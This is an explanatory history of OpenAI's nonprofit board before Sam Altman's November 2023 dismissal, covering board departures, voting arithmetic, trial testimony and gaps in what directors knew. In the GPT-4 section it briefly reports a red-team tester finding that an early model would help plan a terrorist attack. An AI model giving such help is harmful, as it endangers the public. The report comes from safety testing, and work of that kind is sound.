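# Governance tensions at OpenAI before the November 2023 firing of its chief executive

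## OpenAI's structure, its people and the sources for this history

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. In 2023 a charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the business. The charity's directors, known here as the nonprofit board, had authority over the whole group and could choose its chief executive.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by 22 November Altman had a deal to return, under which three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

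The dismissal surprised even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The disagreements behind it were at least a year old, and many of them make sense only given the odd way the company worked.

### A charity with a business underneath

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 because they worried that one person or one profit-seeking company might end up controlling advanced AI. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work.

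As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to sell. By 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid for which the founders had found no existing legal structure that suited. They set up a limited partnership and made the nonprofit its general partner, which gave the nonprofit control. Investors and employees joined as limited partners, with a claim on profits but no control. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.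 Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Most of the staff, then around 100 people, moved to the new company.

OpenAI also had rules meant to keep financial interests from controlling the board's decisions. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

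By 2023 the legal entities had multiplied. The capped-profit subsidiary was now OpenAI Global, LLC, and a holding company for employees and investors sat between it and the nonprofit. Control still ran up to the same board. (The present arrangement is different. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a reorganisation of October 2025 that turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.)

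### Whom the directors served

The directors owed their duty to the mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the general rule to the jury in Musk v. Altman, Musk's later lawsuit against the company, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its purpose. They oversee the managers and leave the managing to them. One of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and they may properly dismiss him if they conclude that he is not advancing the mission.

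Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his criticisms of OpenAI assumed facts that those lawyers supplied. But he is not the only source for the general rule. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* also says that nonprofit boards are responsible for upholding their organisation's mission, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement explicitly put the Charter first. Opponents of the later reorganisation read the founding documents the same way. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* says the founders accepted a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. In a follow-up, Not For Private Gain identified the attorneys general as the enforcers of that duty. Investors could not vote to replace a director.

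That settles whose interests came first, but directors could still disagree in good faith about what served the mission. One might think a rushed product launch endangered the public. Another might think that a rich, fast-moving OpenAI was the best chance of AGI turning out well, and that anything that weakened the company also weakened the mission.

### What Microsoft had

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* recounts that Microsoft pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 restructuring and supplied cloud computing. Microsoft's investments had reached $13 billion by 2023, including a $10 billion deal that year. In return, it got a minority stake in the subsidiary and access to OpenAI's intellectual property, but no seat on the nonprofit board.

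Under the terms then in force, Microsoft would also have lost this access if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. *Non-profit motives*, an unsigned article on the company, says the directors would decide whether AGI had arrived. A handful of people, most of them part-time, could therefore in principle end the largest investor's most valuable right.

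Accounts differ on how much control the nonprofit really had. OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit has always governed the business. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and his colleagues treated the nonprofit as a "shell" once staff and intellectual property had moved into the subsidiary, and Schizer questioned whether the 2023 Microsoft deal was fair to the nonprofit. OpenAI also relied on its deals with Microsoft for the enormous computing power it needed, and that kind of dependence gives an investor influence even without a vote.

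### The board in January 2023

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the dismissal, John Loeber pieced together the board's membership from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023.

| Director | Occupation | Joined | Tie to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 | Co-founder, employee |
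| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | 2017 | Co-founder, employee, chairman of the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | 2017 | Co-founder, employee |
| Reid Hoffman | Founder of LinkedIn, venture investor | 2018 | His charitable foundation invested in the subsidiary |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | 2018 | Quora's chat platform, Poe, partly used and partly competed with OpenAI's products |
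| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | 2018 | Outside director |
| Shivon Zilis | Venture capitalist | 2019 or 2020 | Former adviser to OpenAI; has children with Musk |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | 2021 | Outside director |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology | 2021 | Formerly at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 |

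The joining dates are less certain than they look in a table. Loeber found nothing on how or when McCauley joined, and the date of November 2018 comes from the report of her trial testimony. OpenAI's March 2019 announcement lists Zilis as a director, but she does not appear in the tax filings until the one for 2020. Hoffman's LinkedIn profile gives March 2018 as his start date, but the filing for 2018 does not list him.

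Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all left the board by mid-July 2023. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were then the only directors who did not work at OpenAI, and they are called "the independent directors" in that sense. Loeber thought that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began work on Poe, and that Toner and McCauley, who both advised a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, were too likely to vote together. These are one commentator's opinions, from a day when nobody outside knew the board's reasons for the firing.

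Two executives without board seats also matter. Mira Murati was chief technology officer and became interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman. Jason Kwon was the senior legal executive. He was chief strategy officer by November 2023, but documents from the dispute list him as general counsel. When a lawyer asked Sutskever under oath which title Kwon had held, he could not remember, a small example of how participants' memories can fail in this history.

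### Where the information comes from

In the first weeks, newspapers relied on unnamed sources, who gave different explanations for the firing: Altman had moved too fast on safety, pushed commercial products too hard, been raising money for a chip venture, or lost the directors' trust. Reports of a research breakthrough code-named Q* followed on 22 November. Anonymous sources in a corporate fight usually favor one side, and readers can't tell which. Directors who later spoke under their own names mainly cited doubts about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, so the breakthrough explanation would need better evidence than it had at the time. The early articles remain useful for dates and for what people inside the company were telling each other.

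Toner publicly explained her reasons for removing Altman in May 2024. She gave the account under her own name, so others can respond to it, but she was defending a decision that had ended with her leaving the board, and she was not cross-examined. Two months earlier, the law firm WilmerHale had finished an inquiry for OpenAI's new board and concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". This is the closest thing to an outside finding on the dismissal, and it favours Altman. But OpenAI released no written report, so it is hard to compare the inquiry's reasoning with Toner's.

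Journalists' books followed in 2025, with excerpts in the press. On 1 October 2025 a lawyer read Sutskever two sentences about himself from one of these excerpts, a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey. He had not spoken to Hagey. He confirmed the sentence saying he had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman to be replaced. He corrected the other, which said he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal. He said he had expected them to have no strong feelings either way. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but they are a reason to be careful wherever a book reports what somebody was thinking.

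Sutskever was testifying at a deposition, where witnesses answer questions under oath before trial, in Musk v. Altman. Musk had sued over OpenAI's shift toward profit, first in state court in February 2024 and then, after withdrawing that suit, in federal court in August. The case also covered Altman's 2023 dismissal, which a magistrate judge held relevant. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers wanted to use the dismissal as evidence that Altman and Brockman were dishonest. The case therefore produced sworn testimony from several of the people closest to the events, along with internal messages and memos.

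Sworn testimony is the best evidence available, since a false statement under oath can be a crime and lawyers for both sides can question witnesses. It still needs careful handling, because almost every witness had something at stake. Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Musk wanted them out of their jobs. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman told the court he believed himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". McCauley had voted to remove Altman, and Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI.

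Sutskever had the most conflicting interests. He had founded a rival company, but he testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown in value since he left in 2024, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His counsel instructed him not to say how much the interest was worth. These financial ties give him a reason to go easy on OpenAI, which if anything makes his harsh statements about Altman more believable. His criticism of the board's process, which helped the defence, deserves slightly more suspicion.

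The jury saw McCauley and Murati on video, and the lawyers played only segments of McCauley's testimony. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Murati described Altman as sowing distrust among his executives, but also said that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive. A lawyer could use her testimony to support either side by choosing which clip to play. Press reports shorten the clips further.

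Sworn testimony can still rest on hearsay. Much of what Sutskever told the independent directors had come from Murati, and he testified that he had believed it without checking with the others involved. Messages and memos from 2023 were written without hindsight, but they record only what their writers believed or wanted a reader to believe.

At the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety because the case concerned a charitable trust. The testimony therefore has much more detail on whether Altman was candid than on whether anything OpenAI built was dangerous.

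### What the jury decided

The jury considered two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first alleged that they had betrayed the purpose for which Musk gave about $38 million. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. The limits were three years for the first claim and two for the second. *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang but a whimper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that the finding means Musk knew or should have known enough to sue earlier. Musk maintained that he had grasped the breach only in late 2022, around the time of the $10 billion Microsoft deal, but he had discussed a for-profit arm with the other founders in 2017 and 2018.

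The jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision. She accepted its finding and immediately dismissed the claims as "untimely" (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Local News Matters reported that a further claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach, failed along with the main one. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

The jury cleared Altman and Brockman of liability but did not rule on their conduct, so some coverage was misleading in saying simply that it had cleared them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They made no finding on whether anyone had betrayed the charity, whether Altman had misled his directors, or which witnesses to believe.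 Even a verdict for Musk would have concerned his donations and OpenAI's turn to profit. Nobody asked the jury whether the board had good grounds to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023.

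## How the board fell from nine directors to six and the seats stayed empty

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left OpenAI's nonprofit board in the first seven months of 2023, and nobody replaced them. This was unusual for OpenAI. Loeber found that Adam D'Angelo joined about two months after Musk left in February 2018. Holden Karnofsky, the founder of Open Philanthropy, gave up his seat in the autumn of 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company, and Helen Toner joined at around the same time. In 2023 the directors argued over candidates for months and appointed none. By mid-July the board had six members, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company.

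### Why the three directors left

Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft (The New York Times, *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, 2023). His LinkedIn profile lists his departure from OpenAI's board as January 2023, but the news came out only in March. He said then that he was leaving voluntarily to avoid the appearance of a conflict with his AI investments. He had co-founded Inflection AI, whose chatbot, Pi, competed with ChatGPT.

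Two days after Altman's dismissal, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and had been adamant about it, according to people familiar with the matter. Hoffman thought the conflict of interest was slight and had been telling people that Inflection was largely a way to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Altman did not respond to Semafor's questions, and Hoffman declined to comment.

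The sources are anonymous, and they spoke during a fight over whether Altman would come back. The dates also don't quite match, since Semafor puts Altman's request in the spring and the LinkedIn profile shows Hoffman gone by January. But the two versions fit together well enough. Inflection was a real conflict of interest, because a director with a stake in another chatbot company would have been hearing OpenAI's plans. Altman could have pressed the point because he believed it.

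It looks odd that D'Angelo stayed, since Loeber considers his work on Poe a more direct conflict than Hoffman's. Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board was also arguably a bigger problem than Inflection, given how much Microsoft had at stake in OpenAI, but he did not give it as his reason for leaving.

Zilis's conflict of interest came from her ties to Musk. She had worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, and in July 2022 a news outlet told her it was about to report that he was the father of her twins. She then told Altman and Brockman. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that the board considered whether she should stay and decided that she could. Brockman testified that some directors thought the news was grounds for removing her, and that he, Altman and Sutskever argued for keeping her. So the three executives had sided together in a dispute over board membership more than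 a year before the dismissal.

Zilis was useful on OpenAI's board because she carried messages between Musk and the other founders, who were, as she put it in court, "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". Fortune (2026) reports that this arrangement broke down in 2023, when Musk began building xAI. That February, Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign from the board. Musk's competing effort had become well known, she wrote, and he would be recruiting from OpenAI. She resigned on 23 March.

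In November 2023, Loeber could find no stated reason for Zilis's departure, and commentators were guessing that she left because of her children with Musk. The trial evidence makes that unlikely, because the board had known about the children for eight months and kept her on, whereas Musk's rival company was new.

It is not certain how Zilis would have voted in a crisis, though many people assume she would have backed Altman. She considered him a friend, but she testified that several incidents on the board had made her worry about his candour. One was a proposal that OpenAI sign a large energy supply agreement with Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown it could produce power at scale. Altman and Brockman both had money in Helion, and Zilis called the deal "super out of left field". It is a fairly weak example of poor candour, because both men disclosed their interests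 and stayed out of the vote. Zilis was also testifying in 2026 as Musk's partner, in a lawsuit that he had brought and that she had at one point joined.

Hurd's departure is the easiest to explain. He resigned on 13 July to run for president. American tax law forbids charities of OpenAI's type from taking part in election campaigns, and OpenAI had written the same ban into its certificate of incorporation. The ban does not cover what directors do in their own time, but keeping a presidential candidate on the board would have been risky. Hurd dropped out of the race three months later, and Loeber did not know what to make of that. A reader replied that Hurd's campaign had simply failed, which is probably the full explanation.

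Weeks before Hurd left, Altman had testified to senators that a majority of the board was independent, according to an article carried by AIPressRoom. That was true at the time, by four to three, but Hurd's exit left the board evenly split between executives and outsiders.

### How many votes it took

Whether this mattered for Altman's job depends on the voting rules. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed to register the charity in California, includes its January 2016 bylaws.

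Under those bylaws, any two directors could call a special meeting with at least 48 hours' notice to every director. A quorum was more than half the directors in office. Each director had one vote, the chairman had no tie-breaking vote, and decisions required a majority of those present. Such a majority could remove the chief executive at any time, with or without cause.

Formally, the corporation's "members" elected and removed its directors, and the only members were the directors themselves. They could do this at a meeting or, without warning anyone, by written consent signed by a majority of all the members.

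With six directors in office, then, a quorum was four, and the three independent directors could not hold a valid meeting by themselves. Suppose they had called one anyway to dismiss Altman. The three executives could have stayed away, leaving the meeting without a quorum. Or all three could have come and tied the vote, and a tied motion fails. (There was a gap in the middle. If only one or two of the executives had turned up, three votes would have been a majority of those present. Nobody could have planned on that.)

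With Sutskever's vote, four of the six directors could sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board without telling either of them beforehand. Those four would then be the whole board. The bylaws let the board act without a meeting if every director agreed in writing, so the four could dismiss Altman as chief executive with a second document.

Some of these rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven, so OpenAI must have either amended them or stopped following them by the time it had nine directors. But the principle of majority control seems to have survived. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports, citing documents released by Musk's expert witness David Schizer, that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. It is not a strong source, but it matches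 the 2016 bylaws. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* also reads those bylaws as letting a majority add or remove directors.

If board decisions required a majority of all directors in office, we can calculate how the departures affected the balance of votes, but only by assuming who was loyal to Altman. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. Those five must be Altman himself, Brockman and the three who left. The table below uses that count, although the evidence about Zilis suggests it overstates Altman's support.

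| Stage in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Altman, Brockman and presumed allies | The same group plus Sutskever | Independent directors plus Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hoffman left | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| After Zilis left (23 March) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After Hurd left (13 July) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

After Hoffman left, Altman's presumed allies could no longer win a board vote without Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. If Semafor's sources are right, Altman caused this himself by insisting that Hoffman, a probable supporter, leave.

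Zilis's resignation helped the directors who later removed Altman more than the other departures did. Sutskever and the three independents would have had only half the votes on a board of eight, but their four votes were a majority of the seven directors who remained. They could therefore, in principle, have removed Altman as early as late March, nearly eight months before they did.

Hurd's departure weakened Altman's position. Until 13 July, Altman, Brockman, Hurd and Sutskever could together have elected new directors over the objections of the other three. Afterwards, even with Sutskever, Altman had three votes out of six and needed the vote of an independent director to fill a seat. The departure did not help the three independent directors, because they needed four votes both before and after it.

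Sutskever described the effect of the departures under oath in October 2025. When one of OpenAI's lawyers asked what he had been waiting for before proposing Altman's removal, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said a run of quick departures had brought this about. He had been considering removal for at least a year but objected to the word "planning", since until then it had not been feasible. He could not remember which directors had left or why, so his testimony doesn't establish whether he thought removal had become feasible in March or in July. The order of events he described fits the table. A year before the dismissal, the board still had nine members, and he and the three independents would have been one vote short of a majority.

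### What one more director would have changed

Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed or had an appropriate successor. But with a seventh director loyal to Altman, Sutskever and the independents would still have had four of the seven votes, so Altman needed two more loyal directors to deny them a majority.

| Change to the board of six | Directors | Votes needed to remove Altman | Votes for removal, with Sutskever | Result |
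|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 4 | 4 | Removed |
| One new director loyal to Altman | 7 | 4 | 4 | Removed |
| Two new directors loyal to Altman | 8 | 5 | 4 | Stays |
| Toner leaves and her seat stays empty | 5 | 3 | 3 | Removed |
| Toner leaves and an Altman loyalist replaces her | 6 | 4 | 3 | Stays |

A seventh director could have mattered in other ways, by talking a colleague out of the firing or by warning Altman. Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the move regardless of the vote count.

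Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) describes how Altman tried to get Toner off the board in October 2023, after she published a policy paper. OpenAI disputes parts of that account. If Toner had left and nobody had replaced her, Sutskever would have held the deciding vote. He could have joined D'Angelo and McCauley to remove Altman by three votes to two, or joined Altman and Brockman to elect whomever they liked.

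In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on his blog, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that Toner's exit would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board. In Gwern's view, Altman could have used it to appoint one friendly director and then more, until he permanently controlled the only body that supervised him.

The argument is right about the numbers if Sutskever sided with Altman, as Altman seems to have expected, but it omits a step. Altman needed four of the six votes to remove Toner against her will, and with Brockman and Sutskever he had three. The 2016 bylaws did not stop a director from voting on her own removal. So Altman had to persuade Toner to resign or win over D'Angelo or McCauley.

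### Why the directors could not agree on anyone

The day after the dismissal, Loeber wondered whether the seats were empty because the board was deadlocked. Four days later, The New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the deliberations, that the directors had vetted four candidates for one position but could not agree on whom to appoint. The stalemate had hardened the divide between Altman and Brockman on one side and other board members on the other. A longer New York Times article from December, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, also reports that the directors clashed with Altman over who should fill the three open seats.

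Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) gives more detail about the argument. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of a broadcast about the book, the board spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to appoint, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the safety candidates other directors wanted. The digest names one of them, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. These details deserve some caution because the digest is several steps removed from the original interviews and garbles Cotra's name.

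If the deadlock lasted a year, it began around the end of 2022, when all nine directors were still in place. The argument over adding a safety expert would then have started before any seats were vacant, and the departures turned it from a disagreement about expertise into one about control of the board.

TBPN Digest describes Toner and McCauley as frustrated because they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the GPT models were. Directors in that position have to rely on the executives they are supposed to supervise to explain the risks. A safety expert on the board could have told them which questions to ask and whether the answers made sense.

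TBPN Digest does not give Altman's reasons for resisting Cotra's appointment. He may have objected that she would be the third director from the same circle, after Toner and McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose founder, Karnofsky, was married to one of the founders of Anthropic. McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and part of which prioritises catastrophic risk from AI. Altman could have wanted a safety expert on the board but not one with these ties. The other directors could fairly have replied that much of the research on catastrophic AI risk came from people linked to the movement or its money, so a rule against such links would have excluded many of the best-qualified people.

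Altman had also heard a cruder version of the objection from Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, who repeatedly warned him that effective altruists had taken over the company, according to TBPN Digest. Zvi considers this story false and thinks its only bearing on the firing is that it may have made Altman and his allies paranoid about the board. Such paranoia could also have affected the search for directors, but no one has shown that it did.

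There is little evidence that Altman's side wanted business people on the board, even if the other side wanted safety researchers. Semafor reported that Altman had been trying to add people to the board in the months before his dismissal, but it did not say whom. The best clue comes from the weekend after the firing, when Altman's camp proposed Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware. Both had business experience, but the directors who had dismissed him also turned to the business and political establishment. They encouraged the choice of Bret Taylor, the former chairman of Twitter, and D'Angelo suggested Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary.

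By then most of the staff were close to threatening to leave, so the independent directors had little freedom to hold out for a safety researcher. Still, they were willing to accept people with no background in AI safety as long as those people could stand up to Altman. The Star-Advertiser reports that they asked for new members who could control him. This suggests that independence from Altman mattered to them at least as much as expertise, and helps explain why a long search for an expert could fail even if everyone agreed that the board should have one.

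Altman and Brockman had only two of the board's six votes, so the claim that they "blocked" candidates needs explaining. From late March onward, Sutskever and the independent directors had the four votes needed to appoint someone. Either Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman on appointments, or the directors were unwilling to force a new colleague on a chief executive who objected. Such reluctance would be normal, since boards usually try to choose new members by agreement, and a four-to-two vote would have shown that the board had split.

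Sutskever testified that he had by then been thinking about replacing Altman for a long time, which makes the three-to-three split that kept the seats empty harder to explain. But he also testified that he rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before they discussed Altman's management. They may well have assumed, as most people did, that he was on Altman's side. The split therefore depended partly on what the directors believed about each other.

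Once they believed it, compromise became difficult. On an evenly divided board, the next director to join would break every tie, including a tie over the next appointment. Gwern, inferring the directors' thinking from outside, thought they understood this perfectly well and that this was why they had been unable to agree for so long. His explanation fits The New York Times's report that the directors considered four people for a single position, because it is harder for two sides to agree on filling one seat than several. Filling two seats at once, with each side choosing one director, would have kept the balance, though each side would still have had to trust that the other's choice was what he or she seemed to be.

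Only the sitting directors could elect new ones, so nobody outside the board could break a deadlock. The Economist described the board as "answerable only to itself". The 2016 bylaws provided for annual elections, but each director stayed in office until a successor was chosen, so a deadlocked board could remain in place.

### Whether the board was too small and inexperienced

After the dismissal, many people concluded that the main problem was the quality of the board. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six an unusually small number of directors for a company reportedly valued at $80 billion. AIPressRoom's article said the departures narrowed the board's "bench of experience". Semafor's reporter argued that a startup can be better off with a director who appears to have a conflict than with one who lacks experience. The reporter thought Hoffman had seen everything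 a company like OpenAI might go through, including disputes among managers, and had little to gain by sabotaging it, since even Inflection's failure would not do much harm to his fortune or reputation.

The criticism also came from inside the board. Sutskever testified that the process leading to Altman's removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had been a director for about six years by then, so he was presumably including himself. The remark helped OpenAI's defence, but he had been in the discussions and was criticising a decision he had supported.

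The complaint about the board's size is weaker than the one about its experience. The original bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, so six was close to the founders' design and nine was the exception. Just after Musk left in 2018, the board had only four members, by Loeber's reconstruction. OpenAI was far smaller then, and the directors of a company worth $80 billion have more to oversee, but six people can supervise a chief executive well if they agree on what they are doing. The board's even split, with executives in half the seats, was a worse problem than its size.

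"Inexperienced" is also too blunt a word for these directors. D'Angelo had been chief technology officer of Facebook before he ran Quora, and he had sat on OpenAI's board for more than five years. McCauley had been a chief executive and had served for about as long. Toner was the newest of the three, with two years on the board and a career in policy research. None of them had Hoffman's standing among investors, and Bloomberg News notes that they were unpaid. They probably lacked practice in removing a powerful founder, but that bears mostly on how they carried out the decision, and less on whether they had good reason to make it or why there were so few of them.

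Hoffman's supporters also tend to assume that a stronger board would have protected Altman. Semafor's reporter regretted the loss of someone who might have stopped the dismissal. A director who thought Altman needed closer supervision could have seen Hoffman, with his stature and probable sympathy for Altman, as an obstacle, and Hoffman's experience does not settle which view was right.

Altman also had a large part in making the board what it was. Zvi argues this most sharply, saying that Altman knew plenty of well-qualified people who would have supported him but let three allies leave without replacing them, a "truly epic level of incompetence". Zvi believes the directors were right to fire Altman, so harsh criticism from him is unsurprising, but he is also rejecting a flattering picture of Altman as a master of corporate politics.

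The vote count partly supports Zvi's argument. Before Hoffman left, Altman could have elected a new director with his presumed allies alone. For several more months, until Hurd resigned in July, he could have done it with Sutskever's help. This assumes that Zilis and Hurd would have voted as he wished, which is doubtful for Zilis. Using his allies' votes to appoint more allies, over the outside directors' protests, would also have meant openly taking over the board that was meant to supervise him. Altman may have been patient or careless, or he may have thought that an open break would be worse than an empty seat.

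The independent directors share the blame for the empty seats, since they too failed to settle on any of the four candidates. Their share is hard to judge because The New York Times did not name the four, so it is impossible to tell whether one side or both kept rejecting reasonable people. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held half the seats, so the complaint that outsiders with too little experience were running OpenAI is incomplete. Any one of the three could have given the independent directors the fourth vote they needed to appoint somebody.

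## What directors learned late and how they tried to oversee the company

Even a full board of nine would have depended on Altman for most of what it knew about OpenAI. The outside directors were part-time and unpaid, with careers elsewhere. They relied on board meetings, emails and answers to the questions they thought to ask. Altman and Brockman had the most say over what information reached them.

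A chief executive can't report everything to the board and has to judge what directors need to hear. A director who hears about something late usually can't tell from that one case whether the chief executive thought it trivial, forgot it, or preferred her not to know. McCauley told the jury that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

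The technology made oversight harder. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Directors therefore had to ask whether the right people had reviewed a model and what they had decided. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel separate from the nonprofit board, to review potentially risky models before release. Toner said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

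### GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI showed the directors GPT-4, then its most advanced model, in the summer of 2022, well before the public release in March 2023. Toner described the demonstration in a deposition excerpted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). She thought D'Angelo became a more engaged director after seeing how fast the technology was advancing.

The directors saw the model at roughly the same time as Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so Altman was not keeping it from the board at this stage. An unpublished book by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a co-author, which became an exhibit in the case, describes Altman demonstrating the model to Bill Gates and senior Microsoft researchers on 24 August.

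But watching a demonstration is different from using a model. Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, recounts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he got access to GPT-4 through a private preview in August 2022. OpenAI's email encouraged customers to try new uses as well as their existing ones. Labenz later joined the red team, a group that OpenAI asked to look for dangerous behaviour before release.

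One GPT-4 tester found that the first version he tried would help with anything, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI later gave the testers a "Safety" version, which he found almost the same. Worried that the company did not understand what it had built, he told a member of the nonprofit board that the directors needed to try GPT-4 themselves, and learned that they had not yet done so.

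A customer had therefore spent more time with the model than the directors responsible for overseeing it. The directors were partly to blame, since they could have asked for access. But presenters choose what a demonstration shows, and a director who has just watched an impressive one may not realise that the same model will also help plan an attack.

OpenAI has a good answer to the more alarming part of Labenz's story, since companies recruit red teams to find this sort of behaviour while a model is unfinished, and the public release was still months away. Labenz has since been repeatedly impressed by OpenAI's conduct. His warning is better evidence that the directors had little first-hand knowledge than that the company was reckless. The question in his title remains open, but McCauley did not mention his warning when a lawyer went through the incidents behind the dismissal with her.

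### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath, adding that she had found out from screenshots. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. It led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

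By "we" she must have meant the six directors who did not work at OpenAI.

Zilis, one of the six, supports the account. She testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI. She left the board eight months before the dismissal, so unlike Toner she had no decision of her own to defend. But Robertson and colleagues noted that Musk's lawyers were representing her.

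Some trial coverage confuses ChatGPT with GPT-4. According to Piedmont Exedra, Toner complained that the board did not know about "ChatGPT-4" beforehand. She almost certainly did not mean GPT-4, since by her own account the directors had seen it that summer.

The defence of Altman is that ChatGPT looked like a minor release. OpenAI called it a free "research preview". It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, and outside developers could already use closely related models. The main novelty was a simple chat window. People at OpenAI did not expect it to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Chief executives don't normally ask their boards to approve research demonstrations, and Altman had no obvious reason to treat this one differently, given what he knew in November 2022.

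That defence is fairly strong against the idea that Altman was hiding the launch, but weaker against what Toner inferred from the episode. OpenAI was about to give the public a conversational AI system for free, and a charity worried about the effects of AI might want its directors to know about such a step. A two-line email would have told them, and Toner was not saying that they should have had a veto. Altman told the board nothing false about ChatGPT, but the episode suggests that keeping the directors informed was a low priority for him. Much of the episode's fame comes from what ChatGPT later became.

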